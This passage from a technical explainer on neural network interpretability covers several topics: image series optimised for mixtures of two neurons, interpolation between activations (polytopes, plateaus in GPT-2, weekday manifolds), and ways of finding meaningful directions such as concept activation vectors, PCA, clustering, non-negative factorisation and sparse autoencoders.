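A + B = 6,464 / 3 ≈ 2,155

If the separate scores are close to the highest the units can reach, unit 476 must have contributed at least 2,155 − 1,673 = 482 to this sum, and unit 460 at least 2,155 − 1,281 = 874. These are 38 and 52 per cent of what the units reached alone. The comparison isn't exact, because this run adjusted pixel values instead of waves, but it suggests that one image can excite both units substantially. In the middle frame of a series, such an image would score 1,077, well above the 836 for unit 460 alone.

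For the six-frame series with shared and unique parts, the ceiling is 3 × 2,954 = 8,861, and the total of 7,414 is 84 per cent of it. So sharing didn't noticeably lower the score, which fits the argument that it leaves the objective unchanged. With the penalty added, the total rose to 7,277 after 512 steps but fell to 6,642 after 1,024. A difference of a few hundred points between two series therefore means little unless it recurs over many runs.

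### Reading a sequence

One might expect an even mixture of weights to produce an even mixture of activations. Whether it does depends on which pairs of activations an image can produce. The table below lists the best pair for each frame in five invented cases, in which neither neuron can exceed 10:

| Pairs that images can produce | w = 0 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.75 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
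| Any pair up to (10, 10) | (10, any) | (10, 10) | (10, 10) | (10, 10) | (any, 10) |
| Pairs on the curve A² + B² = 100 | (10, 0) | (9.5, 3.2) | (7.1, 7.1) | (3.2, 9.5) | (0, 10) |
| Pairs on the line A + B = 10 | (10, 0) | (10, 0) | all tie | (0, 10) | (0, 10) |
| Only (10, 0), (0, 10) and (6, 6) | (10, 0) | (10, 0) | (6, 6) | (0, 10) | (0, 10) |
| Only (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) | (10, 0) | (10, 0) | (10, 0) or (0, 10) | (0, 10) | (0, 10) |

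If the neurons don't interfere with each other, every frame between the ends can excite both fully, so these frames all look much the same and contain both patterns. The series changes gradually only if giving up a little of one neuron's activation at first gains a lot of the other's, as on the curve. If the trade-off is a straight line, the series switches abruptly, even though the network can produce every mixture on the line.

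A switch also need not come in the middle. If units 476 and 460 traded off along a straight line between 1,281 and 1,673, the switch would come at the weight where both ends score the same:

(1 − w) × 1,281 = w × 1,673, so w ≈ 0.43

The middle frame would then reflect only unit 460, because its scores are larger. Dividing each neuron's activations by its own maximum, as Hamblin and colleagues did for their pairs, would move the switch to 0.5.

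A middle frame may also contain a pattern that appears at neither end. As in any joint image, the pattern could be a joint feature or a facet missing from one neuron's own image. It could also be an accident of the random start, in which case it should disappear when one repeats the series from different noise. The ovals in the Lucid series are a possible example, though they may be an early form of the eyes that appear later in the series.

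The most useful addition to the pictures is a record of A and B for every frame. If each search finds the best image for its weights, A never rises from one frame to the next and B never falls. Later frames give relatively less weight to A, so if a later frame's best image had more of A, it would also have scored higher than the earlier image under the earlier weights. If A falls and then rises again, a search has therefore failed, and the rise is not a finding about the network. This rule holds for the plain objective, with or without a shared part, but the penalty can break it.

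A smooth sequence alone is weak evidence about the neurons. Mordvintsev and colleagues also used a separate small network to draw each picture, calculating each pixel's colour from its position. They then turned one optimised picture into another by interpolating between the two networks' weights. The frames in between looked attractive, but nobody had optimised them for a mixture of neurons, so their smoothness came from the drawing method.

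Malov used Lucent to animate combinations of two neurons, weighting them by sin φ and cos φ and changing φ in equal steps, so the weights could be negative as well as positive. He noticed four phases in the animation, and assumed that each depends on which neuron has the larger weight in absolute size and whether that weight is positive or negative. The phases would then change at the diagonals, where the two weights are equal in size, as expected if the neurons trade off. If the neurons didn't interfere, the phases would instead change where one of the weights passes through zero. Malov doesn't report the angles at which the pictures changed, so it's unclear which of these happened.

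He also ran the images through CLIP, which represents each one as 768 numbers, and reduced these to two to plot them. The points formed a rough circle with three clusters. One would expect clusters if the picture stays similar over a range of angles and then changes quickly. But reducing 768 numbers to two can merge or separate groups, which may be why the plot has three clusters and the animation has four phases. The project covers a single pair of neurons and doesn't report their activations.

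### Joint responses that linear weights miss

The last two rows of the table show a more basic problem. Suppose that an image can reach (10, 0), (0, 10) or (4, 4). Their scores at weight w are

10(1 − w), 10w and 4

At least one of the first two scores is always 5 or more, so the joint image, which activates both neurons at (4, 4), never scores highest, however many frames one makes. If the joint image reaches (6, 6) instead, it scores highest when 6 is greater than both 10(1 − w) and 10w, that is, for weights between 0.4 and 0.6.

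Even then, the series may miss the joint image. A series of five frames includes a weight of 0.5 and would show it once. A series of six has weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so the joint image would only tie with a single-neuron image, at 0.4 and 0.6. The aligned series in Lucid has six frames and therefore no even mixture. Adding frames around a switch takes little compute and can find joint images of this kind, but it cannot find (4, 4).

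Finding (4, 4) requires a different objective. The cosine term that Carter and colleagues used for directions ranks (4, 4) above (10, 0) when both neurons have equal weights. One could also multiply the two activations instead of adding them, which gives 16 for (4, 4) and 0 for each of the others. According to Lucent's *Custom Objectives*, users can add, subtract, multiply and divide objectives, and can in principle use any differentiable function. But multiplying the totals before the ReLU also gives a positive result when both are negative, and if both activations are zero, the gradient of their product is zero, so the search has no direction to move in.

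Like any image optimised for a plain sum of channels, a middle frame can also show the two patterns side by side without combining them. Multiplying the neurons' average activations makes this worse. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 10 in the left half of an image and 0 in the right, and the other neuron has the reverse. Both averages are 5, so the image scores 25, while an image where both neurons have an activation of 4 everywhere scores only 16. Multiplying the activations at each position before averaging gives the divided image a score of 0 and the joint image 16. A map of the activations also shows whether both neurons fire in the same places.

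### Later tools and more than two neurons

Lucent has kept Lucid's interpolation function, which assigns the weights automatically across the frames and accepts channels from different layers. Other toolkits offer parts that one could use to build a series. *Feature visualization (Tensorflow)*, the guide to Salesforce's OmniXAI library, lists directions among the available objectives, so one could supply a different direction for each frame. *Channel Algebra*, a tutorial for another tool, optimises sums and differences of two channels in Inception v3, a successor to GoogLeNet. Interpolation between two neurons never reaches their difference, because neither weight becomes negative, but a full sweep by angle, such as Malov's, does.

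The number of frames grows quickly as neurons are added. With weights in steps of a quarter, two neurons need five frames, three need 15, ten need 715 and 100 need 4,421,275. The method therefore cannot cover the hundreds of interacting directions that *Feature Visualization* describes as its limit. Even with two neurons, every frame also activates the rest of the layer in ways that the objective does not constrain. Two neurons that fire together easily in an optimised image may not do so in a photograph that also activates a third.

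## What lies on the straight line between two activations?

In the image series between two neurons, each frame is a new picture that an optimiser made for a different mixture of weights. One can also interpolate between the activations that two real inputs cause. If **a** is a layer's activation vector for the first input and **b** its vector for the second, the points on the straight line between them are

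**h**(t) = (1 − t)**a** + t**b**

At t = 0.5, **h**(t) is the average of the two vectors. Replacing the layer's activations with **h**(t), running the rest of the network and recording the output tests how the later layers treat states between two real ones. If those layers only computed weighted sums, the output would change at a constant rate along the line.

### Regions where the network is linear

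A network with ReLUs is piecewise linear. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) base their account of networks on this fact in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*. Each later neuron divides the layer's activation space with a boundary, firing on one side and staying at zero on the other. Together, these boundaries cut the space into regions called polytopes. Within one polytope, the rest of the network multiplies the activation by a single matrix and adds a constant vector, so the output changes at a constant rate along the line between two activations until the line crosses a boundary.

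Suppose that an activation x rises from 1 to 5, and that two later neurons compute

p = ReLU(x + 1)

q = ReLU(2x − 3)

The path starts with p = 2 and q = 0. It crosses a boundary at x = 1.5, where q begins to fire, and ends with p = 6 and q = 7. If the network's answer depends on whether p or q is larger, the answer changes at x = 4, well after the boundary.

In this example, the layer's activation vector became longer without changing direction, but the vector in the next layer turned from (2, 0) to (6, 7). This is a problem for the idea that a vector's direction carries its meaning and its length carries only the intensity. When Black and colleagues scaled up the activations for a photograph of a cougar in InceptionV1, the network's classification changed to "cheetah".

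Each polytope is identified by its spline code, which has a 1 for each later neuron that fires and a 0 for each that doesn't. In the example, the code changes from 10 to 11. The density of boundaries between two points is measured by counting the digits that differ between their codes and dividing by the distance between the points. The division is necessary because the activations of images from different classes tend to be further apart than those of images from the same class.

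Black and colleagues predicted that boundaries would be denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. They found this in the trained network but not in an untrained one. The difference in density was small but statistically clear, and it grew towards the output.

Black and colleagues also followed arcs, rather than straight lines, between the activations of two images, and sampled 150 random points around each position to estimate the density of boundaries there. On a path between two classes in layer 3a, the network predicted several other classes along the way, and boundaries were densest in the middle, where the prediction changed most. They describe this trend as relatively weak. Averaged over 200 pairs of images, the density in early layers rose about halfway along the path, which they take as a sign that the path had left the range of typical activations.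 The curve was flatter in later layers.

The scaling experiment only partly supported the account. If boundaries mark where a direction's meaning changes, the network's answer should change where boundaries are dense. They were densest about halfway between the original activation vector and zero. When Black and colleagues scaled the vector up, it crossed fewer and fewer boundaries, but the answer still changed often. As in the example with p and q, the answer can change without a boundary nearby. The number of polytopes also grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and Black and colleagues are unsure whether the account's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

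### Plateaus and jumps in language models

Experiments since 2024 have often found that a language model's output barely changes over long stretches of the line and jumps suddenly between them. Language models also have many boundaries, so one might expect a small change at each boundary instead.

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, predicted that small changes to a real activation vector should have little effect, because a network with overlapping features (superposition) has to suppress their interference before it builds up over many layers. They took vectors from an early layer of GPT-2 small, turned them in random directions without changing their length, and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. The probabilities hardly changed until the vector had turned by about 40 degrees. Vectors drawn from a normal distribution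 didn't have such a plateau around them.

The plateau fits the prediction but doesn't establish superposition. Heimersheim and Mendel acknowledge that the result may only mean that GPT-2 behaves oddly when its activations are unusual. They also found that moving towards another real activation affected the output sooner than moving in a random direction. Heimersheim later became less confident in this second result, because Lee and Heimersheim (2024) found in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that the choice of random directions could explain much of the difference.

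In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) tested points on the straight line **h**(t) between two prompts' activations. They recorded the residual stream after the first layer at each prompt's last token, then replaced the first prompt's vector with each of 50 evenly spaced points between it and the second's. For each point, they measured how far the final layer's activations had moved, as a share of the total distance between the two ends.

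For three pairs of prompts, including "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence with "in" instead of "very", the output barely changed at first along the line between their activations, then changed sharply, then barely changed again. For three pairs with similar meanings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the residual stream contains stable regions, where the output hardly changes, and that similar prompts share a region.

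They repeated this with 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books, in two families of models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were sharper in larger models and grew sharper during training. In models with random weights, the curves were nearly straight. Similar experiments gave similar results on GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama, but not on Gemma.

Whether the regions correspond to meanings is less certain. A slope of 1 along the whole path would mean a perfectly even change. Pairs whose steepest slope was below 1.2 consistently had the same last token, while pairs with a steepest slope above 10 had different ones. But some pairs with the same last token had little else in common, such as a passage ending in "And when the" and another ending in "how much I am in the". The experiment changes only the last token's vector, after a single layer, so the regions may reflect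 that token's identity as much as the passage's meaning.

A stable region is much larger than a polytope. Janiak and colleagues counted the gates in the last layer (values that control how much a neuron passes on) whose sign differed between the two ends of a path. They typically found hundreds or thousands, although the output usually jumped only once. A jump therefore can't be the effect of crossing a single polytope boundary.

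Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, traced the jump through GPT-2 Large. Each layer made the plateaus a little flatter and the jump a little steeper. Fixing the outputs of the attention blocks at their average over the path changed the curves little, but doing the same to the MLP blocks removed the plateaus. They also counted how many MLP neurons switched between positive and negative output at each step, and found a moderate rise at the jump. This links the stable regions to the polytope account, though the jump involves many boundaries close together rather than a single one.

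A simple calculation shows how small effects can add up to a jump. Suppose that each layer moves a point that is a share s of the way from **a** to **b** to the position

3s² − 2s³

This function leaves 0, 0.5 and 1 where they are and pulls other points gently towards the nearer end. A point that starts at 0.4 moves to 0.35 after one layer, 0.20 after three and 0.03 after five. By symmetry, a point that starts at 0.6 ends at 0.97. Two points that started a fifth of the path apart end up almost at opposite ends, although each layer moves them only a little.

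Whether the output changes smoothly or in jumps depends on the two inputs and on how many layers lie between the interpolation and the measurement. It can also depend on how the vector is made. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activation vectors from directions learned by a sparse autoencoder, and these had no plateaus like those around real activations. The network therefore does not always respond to a sum of meaningful directions as it does to a real activation.

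### When a feature forms a curve

So far, the two activations came from inputs that were unrelated or differed in one word. The straight line is also a poor path between activations for two values of the same property if the activations for that property's values lie on a curve.

Some neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1 respond to curved lines. Suppose that a family of eight such neurons covers all orientations, with preferred angles of 0, 45, 90 degrees and so on, and that each neuron's activation is the cosine of the difference between its preferred angle and the angle of the line (or zero if the cosine is negative). Most angles then excite several neighbouring neurons, and the angle can be read only from the whole family. The table gives the activations of five of the neurons for lines at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, and for the average of the first and last:

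| Input | −45° neuron | 0° neuron | 45° neuron | 90° neuron | 135° neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line at 0° | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Line at 90° | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Average of the two | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Line at 45° | 0 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 |

The average of the two activations peaks at the correct neuron, but it is weaker and more spread out than the activations for a real line at 45 degrees, and looks more like a faint mixture of both lines. As the angle of a real line changes, the activation vector follows a closed curve rather than a straight line.

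Language models have a similar curve for the days of the week. Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that the activations for the seven days form a circle in calendar order, as Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, recount. On a circle of radius 1 with equal spacing, neighbouring days are 360 / 7 ≈ 51.4 degrees apart, so Monday and Thursday are about 154 degrees apart. If Monday is at (1, 0), Thursday is at about (−0.90, 0.43), and their midpoint is

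((1 − 0.90) / 2, (0 + 0.43) / 2) ≈ (0.05, 0.22)

The midpoint of two unit vectors with an angle Ω between them has length cos(Ω/2). Here that length is only 0.22, so the midpoint lies deep inside the circle. Its dot product is 0.20 with the directions for Tuesday and Wednesday, and 0.05 with those for Monday and Thursday. By comparison, the point for Monday has a dot product of 1 with its own direction.

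Spherical interpolation stays on the circle by moving along the arc at a constant speed:

**h**(t) = [sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin Ω] **a** + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω] **b**

The two paths from Monday to Thursday compare as follows, with Tuesday at 51.4 degrees and Wednesday at 102.9:

| t | Straight line: length | Straight line: angle | Arc: length | Arc: angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0° | 1 | 0° |
| 1/3 | 0.39 | 21.5° | 1 | 51.4° |
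| 1/2 | 0.22 | 77.1° | 1 | 77.1° |
| 2/3 | 0.39 | 132.7° | 1 | 102.9° |
| 1 | 1 | 154.3° | 1 | 154.3° |

The arc from Monday to Thursday reaches Tuesday after a third of the path and Wednesday after two thirds. Along the straight line, the angle changes by 111 degrees in the middle third, passing the angles of both Tuesday and Wednesday. If the later layers respond mainly to the angle, the output will seem to jump from Monday to Thursday, even if those layers have no plateaus.

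The formula needs an adjustment if the two activation vectors have different lengths. Shinkle and Heimersheim use it to choose the direction of each intermediate vector, then change the length evenly from one end to the other. This keeps the intermediate vectors from becoming unusually short.

But spherical interpolation follows the circle of days only if the circle is centred at zero. Otherwise, one has to find the circle before interpolating along it. Suppose all seven vectors also share a third coordinate of 5, which represents what the days have in common. The full vectors for Monday and Thursday are then only 22 degrees apart, and the arc between them is almost a straight line. At the arc's midpoint, the part that distinguishes the days has a length of 0.23, compared with 0.22 at the midpoint of the straight line.

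### Following the curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared straight and curved paths between activations in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the layer 28 activations over all questions with the same answer. They then fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. For each pair of days, they replaced the model's activations with each of 50 points along either the curve or the straight line between the two averages, and recorded the probability of each answer.

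The probability moved steadily from one day to the next along the curve, but jumped between days that are not neighbours along the straight line. Near the midpoint of the straight line, words unrelated to the task were sometimes more probable than any single day. Wurgaft and colleagues also measured how well distances between activations match distances between the model's output probabilities. For days, the correlation with output distances was 0.99 for distances along the curve and 0.89 for straight-line distances. For people's ages, which lie on an open curve, the correlations were 0.999 and 0.36.

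*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) tried to shift a model's numerical predictions from an average of 300 towards 700 by adding a fixed direction. When the average reached 500, the predictions were spread much more widely than before. Following a curve through real activations instead kept the spread about the same. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports that curved paths help most where the activations are strongly curved, which suggests that a straight line is often good enough elsewhere.

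A fitted curve can also miss the real activations, because only a few averages determine it. In two-dimensional plots from *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026), both the straight line from Sunday to Wednesday and the fitted curve leave the cloud of real activations, while a path learned from the individual activations stays inside it. For months, the fitted curve makes a wide arc through regions with few activations and produces blurred output probabilities.

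### Are there states between the days?

A curve can pass through all seven days without the points between them meaning anything. Gupta and colleagues tested this by moving around the circle in equal steps in layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B, using prompts such as "On Monday, she missed her train" with the day varied. The output changed in a staircase pattern, little near each day and quickly between days.

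Gupta and colleagues also measured sensitivity, meaning how much a tiny change in the layer 2 activations alters layer 28. Sensitivity had seven low points, one at each day, which extended inwards and outwards from the circle like spokes. The low points also appeared in Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, though in GPT-2 XL they were clearest for movements around the circle. When Gupta and colleagues removed the seven words for the days from the output calculation, the pattern became weaker but didn't vanish, so the steps probably don't come only from those words.

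The researchers tested whether a point between Monday and Tuesday represents late Monday, and found little evidence that it does. They ran sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}" through the model, using 22 times of day and all seven days. Later times moved the activations towards the next day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activations halfway to the next day barely changed the hour the model predicted for a train's departure.

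Activations from sentences that expressed uncertainty about the day, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", didn't fill the gaps either. They varied mainly along the spokes. Nearly 50,000 web page excerpts ending in the name of a day also formed seven clusters, with few activations in between.

This can be reconciled with the steady change that Wurgaft and colleagues found, because they intervened in layer 28 of 32, where only a few layers remain to sharpen a difference. Gupta and colleagues also saw a smoother response when they intervened there. Layer 28 is also close to the output, so a smooth path may only shift probability from one answer to another. Wurgaft's result shows that the curve is a good path for controlling the answer. The layer 2 results are stronger evidence of what the model represents, and they favour seven separate states arranged in a circle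 over a continuous scale.

### What remains of directions, and what might replace them

Directions still work well for reading out which day a point on the circle represents. One takes the point's dot product with each day's direction and picks the day with the highest score. At Monday, the scores are 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, and less for the others. Directions work less well for changing the day, since adding more and more of the Thursday direction moves the activations off the circle.

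A straight direction can also have the intended effect in the same model. In the experiment on train times, Gupta and colleagues moved the activations along the difference between late and early hours, after removing the part that lay in the plane of the circle. This shifted the predicted time by one to two hours. Black and colleagues found directions in GPT-2 and InceptionV1 that mostly kept one meaning across many polytopes, although they expect some directions to be valid only locally. One can check whether a given direction keeps its meaning by adding it in different amounts and to different inputs.

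Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, propose to make the curve itself the unit of explanation. A manifold, in this sense, is a line or surface, usually curved, that has few dimensions of its own but lies in a space with many. In their model, an activation vector is a sum of points on several manifolds:

**x** = **f**₁(m₁) + **f**₂(m₂) + …

Each m is a position, such as a day or a temperature, on one manifold, and each **f** converts this position into a vector. If every manifold is a straight ray from zero, the formula becomes the sum of feature directions in the linear representation hypothesis, so the proposal extends that hypothesis.

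Bhalla and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B cover such manifolds in pieces, much as the imagined line detectors cover all angles. On the curve for years, some learned features responded to the last digit, so they became active every ten years, and others carried information about the decade. Each feature alone shows part of the curve but not its shape. To find groups of features that cover the same manifold, they used a statistical model of which features tend to occur together and which exclude each other. This method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias.

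Bhalla and colleagues also report that the output changes smoothly between averages such as those for Wednesday and Thursday, which they take as evidence that the manifolds affect the model's behaviour. The weekday experiments show why smooth output does not establish that the points in between mean anything. Bhalla and colleagues say that the word "manifold" is partly convention and partly hope. Their method also found a structure that nobody had looked for, which seems to encode how imprecise a scientific measurement is. Imprecision is a more natural candidate for a continuous scale than days are, but one would still have to check whether real texts occupy the whole curve and whether moving along it changes the model's estimate of the error.

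## How are useful directions found instead of guessed?

An image optimised for a direction can only be as informative as the direction itself. In 2017, *Feature Visualization* acknowledged having "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions", and left open whether any direction is particularly meaningful. Researchers have since tried to find directions by specifying what a good one should achieve and using an algorithm to search for the weight to give each neuron. Some methods need examples labelled by a person, while others need only activations and an assumption about how they are built up.

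A small invented table is enough to compare them:

| Picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Cat and car | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Cat and car in fog | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In this table, a cat adds equal amounts to neurons 1 and 2, and a car adds equal amounts to neurons 2 and 3. A method that recovers what produced the activations should therefore find the directions (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), which are (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0, 0.71, 0.71) when scaled to length 1.

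### Starting from labelled examples

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, start with a concept a person has in mind, such as "striped". They collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, run both sets through the network, and record the activations in one layer. They then train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The classifier takes the dot product of the activations with a list of weights, adds a constant, and labels the picture "striped" if the total is positive. The weights form a direction at right angles to the boundary between the two classes, which Kim and colleagues call a concept activation vector. For some concepts, they used only 30 pictures from a search engine.

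The direction depends on the negative examples as well as the positive ones. In the table, three pictures contain a cat, and the fourth shows a car and no cat. The classifier that leaves the widest gap between the two groups has the direction (0.71, 0, −0.71), which gives the car picture a score of −2.83 and the cat pictures 0 or more. Cats don't affect neuron 3. Its weight is negative only because the picture without a cat shows a car. If that picture were blank instead, with all activations at zero, the same procedure would give (0.41, 0.82, 0.41), which has a positive weight on neuron 3. Kim and colleagues deliberately use this effect to find out what distinguishes stripes from similar textures, with dotted and meshed pictures as the negative examples.

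Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, fitted such weights for 1,189 concepts from Broden, the labelled collection behind *Network Dissection*. They mainly studied an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. To detect whether a picture contains a concept, they averaged each channel over the grid and learned one weight per channel. To mark where the concept is, they first turned each activation into a vote, which is 1 if the activation is in the channel's top 0.5 per cent and 0 otherwise. They then marked the places where

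w₁ × vote₁ + w₂ × vote₂ + … > 0

Strictly, the weights for marking are a direction in the space of votes, not in activation space, because a vote depends only on whether an activation exceeds its threshold, not on how far.

On average, the learned combinations did better than the best single channel at both tasks, and for some colours they did up to four times as well. Fong and Vedaldi then kept only the channels with the largest weights and retrained the classifier. In conv5, which has 256 channels, detection stopped improving at about 50 channels for most types of concept, and at about 15 for scenes. Marking was best with 8 channels for materials and parts of objects, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours. Materials and parts got worse beyond 8 channels, possibly because the extra weights overfitted the training pictures. The channels with the largest weights aren't necessarily the smallest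 set that would work, so a concept may need fewer channels than these numbers suggest.

Labelled examples are useful when researchers already know which concept they are looking for. Barez and colleagues report that simple linear classifiers have outperformed sparse autoencoders at detecting known concepts in language models. But each concept needs its own labelled examples, and the method cannot find a concept that nobody thought to label.

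### Why a good predictor may not matter to the network

A classifier that works shows that a layer contains information about a concept. It doesn't show that later layers use this information. Kim and colleagues therefore add a separate test. If h is the network's score for a class, **a** the layer's activations and **v** the concept's direction, the class's sensitivity to the concept is

S = ∇h(**a**) · **v**

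S is the rate at which the score rises when the activations move along **v**. The result for a class is the share of its pictures for which S is positive. For zebras and stripes, this is the share of zebra pictures in which a small push towards "striped" would raise the zebra score.

The cat direction from the table, (0.71, 0, −0.71), predicts cats perfectly, but the rest of the network may not use it. If that part computes h = a₂, the gradient is (0, 1, 0), so S is zero for every picture and moving along the cat direction doesn't change the output.

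A positive result can also be misleading. Suppose h = −a₃, so the output falls when there is a car and does not depend on cats. Adding a cat changes the activations along (1, 1, 0), which leaves the output unchanged. But the gradient is (0, 0, −1), so S is 0.71 for every picture, which wrongly suggests that the output depends on cats. S is positive because the direction also includes the absence of cars, which came from the negative example.

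Kim and colleagues warn that even a random set of pictures produces a concept activation vector. They treat every channel at every position as an axis, which would give 103,488 axes in GoogLeNet's mixed4d. In a space that large, a flat boundary can separate a few hundred points no matter how they are labeled, unless the points line up in some special way. They therefore train the classifier many times, typically 500, with different random pictures as negatives, and accept a concept only if the share of pictures with positive sensitivity differs consistently from one half.

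Repeating the training with different random pictures rules out accidental directions, but it doesn't separate concepts that regularly occur together. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" direction, the top three showed pinstripes, so the direction apparently contains something about suits. Repeating the training wouldn't remove that association, since the pictures of CEOs would stay the same.

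### Grouping activations without labels

Without labels, the algorithm needs some other target. These are the results of three common choices for the four pictures, with the classifier for comparison:

| Method | What it looks for | Directions it finds, at length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, cat against the car picture | The widest gap between labelled groups | (0.71, 0, −0.71) |
| Principal components | The most variation, in perpendicular directions | (0.71, 0, −0.71) and (0.41, 0.82, 0.41) |
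| k-means with three groups | The smallest angles within each group | (0.71, 0.71, 0), (0, 0.71, 0.71) and (0.41, 0.82, 0.41) |
| Non-negative factorisation with two parts | The smallest error without negative numbers | (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0, 0.71, 0.71) |

Principal component analysis subtracts the average activation vector **m** and then looks for the direction **v** of length 1 that maximises

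Σ ((**a**ᵢ − **m**) · **v**)²

where the sum covers all pictures. The next component does the same among directions perpendicular to the earlier ones. In the table, the first component accounts for 57 per cent of the variation and contrasts cats with cars. The second accounts for the rest and measures how much there is in the picture overall. Neither corresponds to a cat or a car. They couldn't both do so, because the directions for cats and cars are 60 degrees apart and principal components have to be perpendicular. Barez and colleagues make the same objection to using the method on real networks, where features often overlap.

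Averaging similar activations, as in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, is another way to get directions that occur in practice. The atlas is a map with one average per cell. Cells with more vectors are larger, and each has the label of the class that its average most supports. OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* presents the map as a way to see what interactions between neurons can represent. An average **c** is the point that minimises

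Σ |**a**ᵢ − **c**|²

over the vectors in its cell. If the two joint pictures in the table shared a cell, their average would be (2, 4, 2). This is a real combination of neurons, but averaging doesn't separate it into a cat and a car.

k-means clustering also chooses the groups. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, used a version based on cosine similarity. It starts with k directions, assigns each activation vector to the direction with the smallest angle, replaces each direction by the average direction of its group, and repeats. The aim is to maximise

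Σ cos(angle between **a**ᵢ and the direction of its group)

Every picture belongs to exactly one group, so a picture of a cat and a car needs a group of its own. If the pictures in the table are split into only two groups, the best solution puts the car alone and merges the cat with the two joint pictures, which gives the blurred direction (0.52, 0.80, 0.28). Putting the cat alone and merging the car with the joint pictures would be just as good, so the result depends on the starting point. In practice, the choice of k may matter less. Klindt and colleagues tried 128, 256 and 512 directions in a layer with 256 channels, and the directions scored about equally well on their measure of interpretability.

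Non-negative matrix factorisation does allow a picture to contain several things. It approximates the table of activations A as a product

A ≈ ZF, with no negative number in Z or F

and minimises the squared error. Each row of F is the direction of one part, and each row of Z lists how much of every part a picture contains. The third picture, for example, becomes

(3, 6, 3) = 3 × (1, 1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1, 1)

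Two parts reproduce all four pictures exactly, and they are the only two non-negative parts that do, apart from their scale. Any other pair would have to lie further apart in the same plane to reproduce both the cat and the car, and would then need a negative weight. The pair is unique because one picture shows only a cat and another shows only a car. If every picture showed both, many pairs of parts would fit.

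*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) applied this method to GoogLeNet, with the positions in a single image as the table's rows and the channels as its columns. This reduced hundreds of channels to a few groups, each of which can be shown as an optimised picture. The groups explain only that image, so each new image needs its own calculation. One can also choose what the groups preserve by factorising something other than the activations. Factorising the gradients gives groups that show what would change the network's answer, and factorising each neuron's estimated contribution to the answer gives groups that show what caused it. The article reports that groups without negative numbers seemed more independent and meaningful, but it did not measure this.

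### Sparse autoencoders

Principal components can never outnumber the neurons. But if the layer represents its features in superposition, it has more features than neurons, and no set of perpendicular axes can contain them all. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that can learn more directions than the layer has neurons. Its encoder converts an activation vector **a** into a long list of feature strengths:

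z_j = ReLU(**w**_j · **a** + b_j)

Here **w**_j is the encoder's list of weights for feature j, and b_j is a constant. The decoder tries to rebuild the activations from these strengths:

**â** = z₁**d**₁ + z₂**d**₂ + … + **c**

Each **d** is the direction of a feature and **c** is a constant vector. Training adjusts all these numbers over a large set of activations to minimise

|**a** − **â**|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

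The first term measures the error, and the second penalises active features. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less exact reconstruction.

Training penalises the sum of the strengths, which changes when any strength changes slightly and so provides a gradient. Penalising the number of active features would be more direct, but that number doesn't respond to such small changes. Training also has to keep every **d** at length 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty without switching off any features, by halving all the strengths and doubling the lengths of the directions.

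When there are more directions than neurons, the same point can be written as a combination of directions in more than one way. The penalty resolves this ambiguity. In the earlier example of superposition, two neurons represented a cat, a car and a palm tree along three directions 120 degrees apart. These directions add up to zero, so the point for a single cat can be written as 1 × cat or as 2 × cat + 1 × car + 1 × palm tree. The strengths add up to 1 in the first case and 4 in the second, so the penalty favours the first, which is correct. This works because few features are present at once.

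Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, base the general argument on compressed sensing. This theory describes when one can recover a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a smaller set of measurements. The theory also requires features to combine by addition, and the paper offers some evidence that they do. When the researchers added a vision network's activations for a picture of an elephant to its activations for a picture of a pink ball, the sum resembled its activations for a picture with both. The same was true of photographs of a dog and a cat, and ten further examples supported the result. Their proof that networks represent features this way assumes that the data come from a hidden list of features, an assumption they acknowledge is controversial.

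### Reading a feature and writing it

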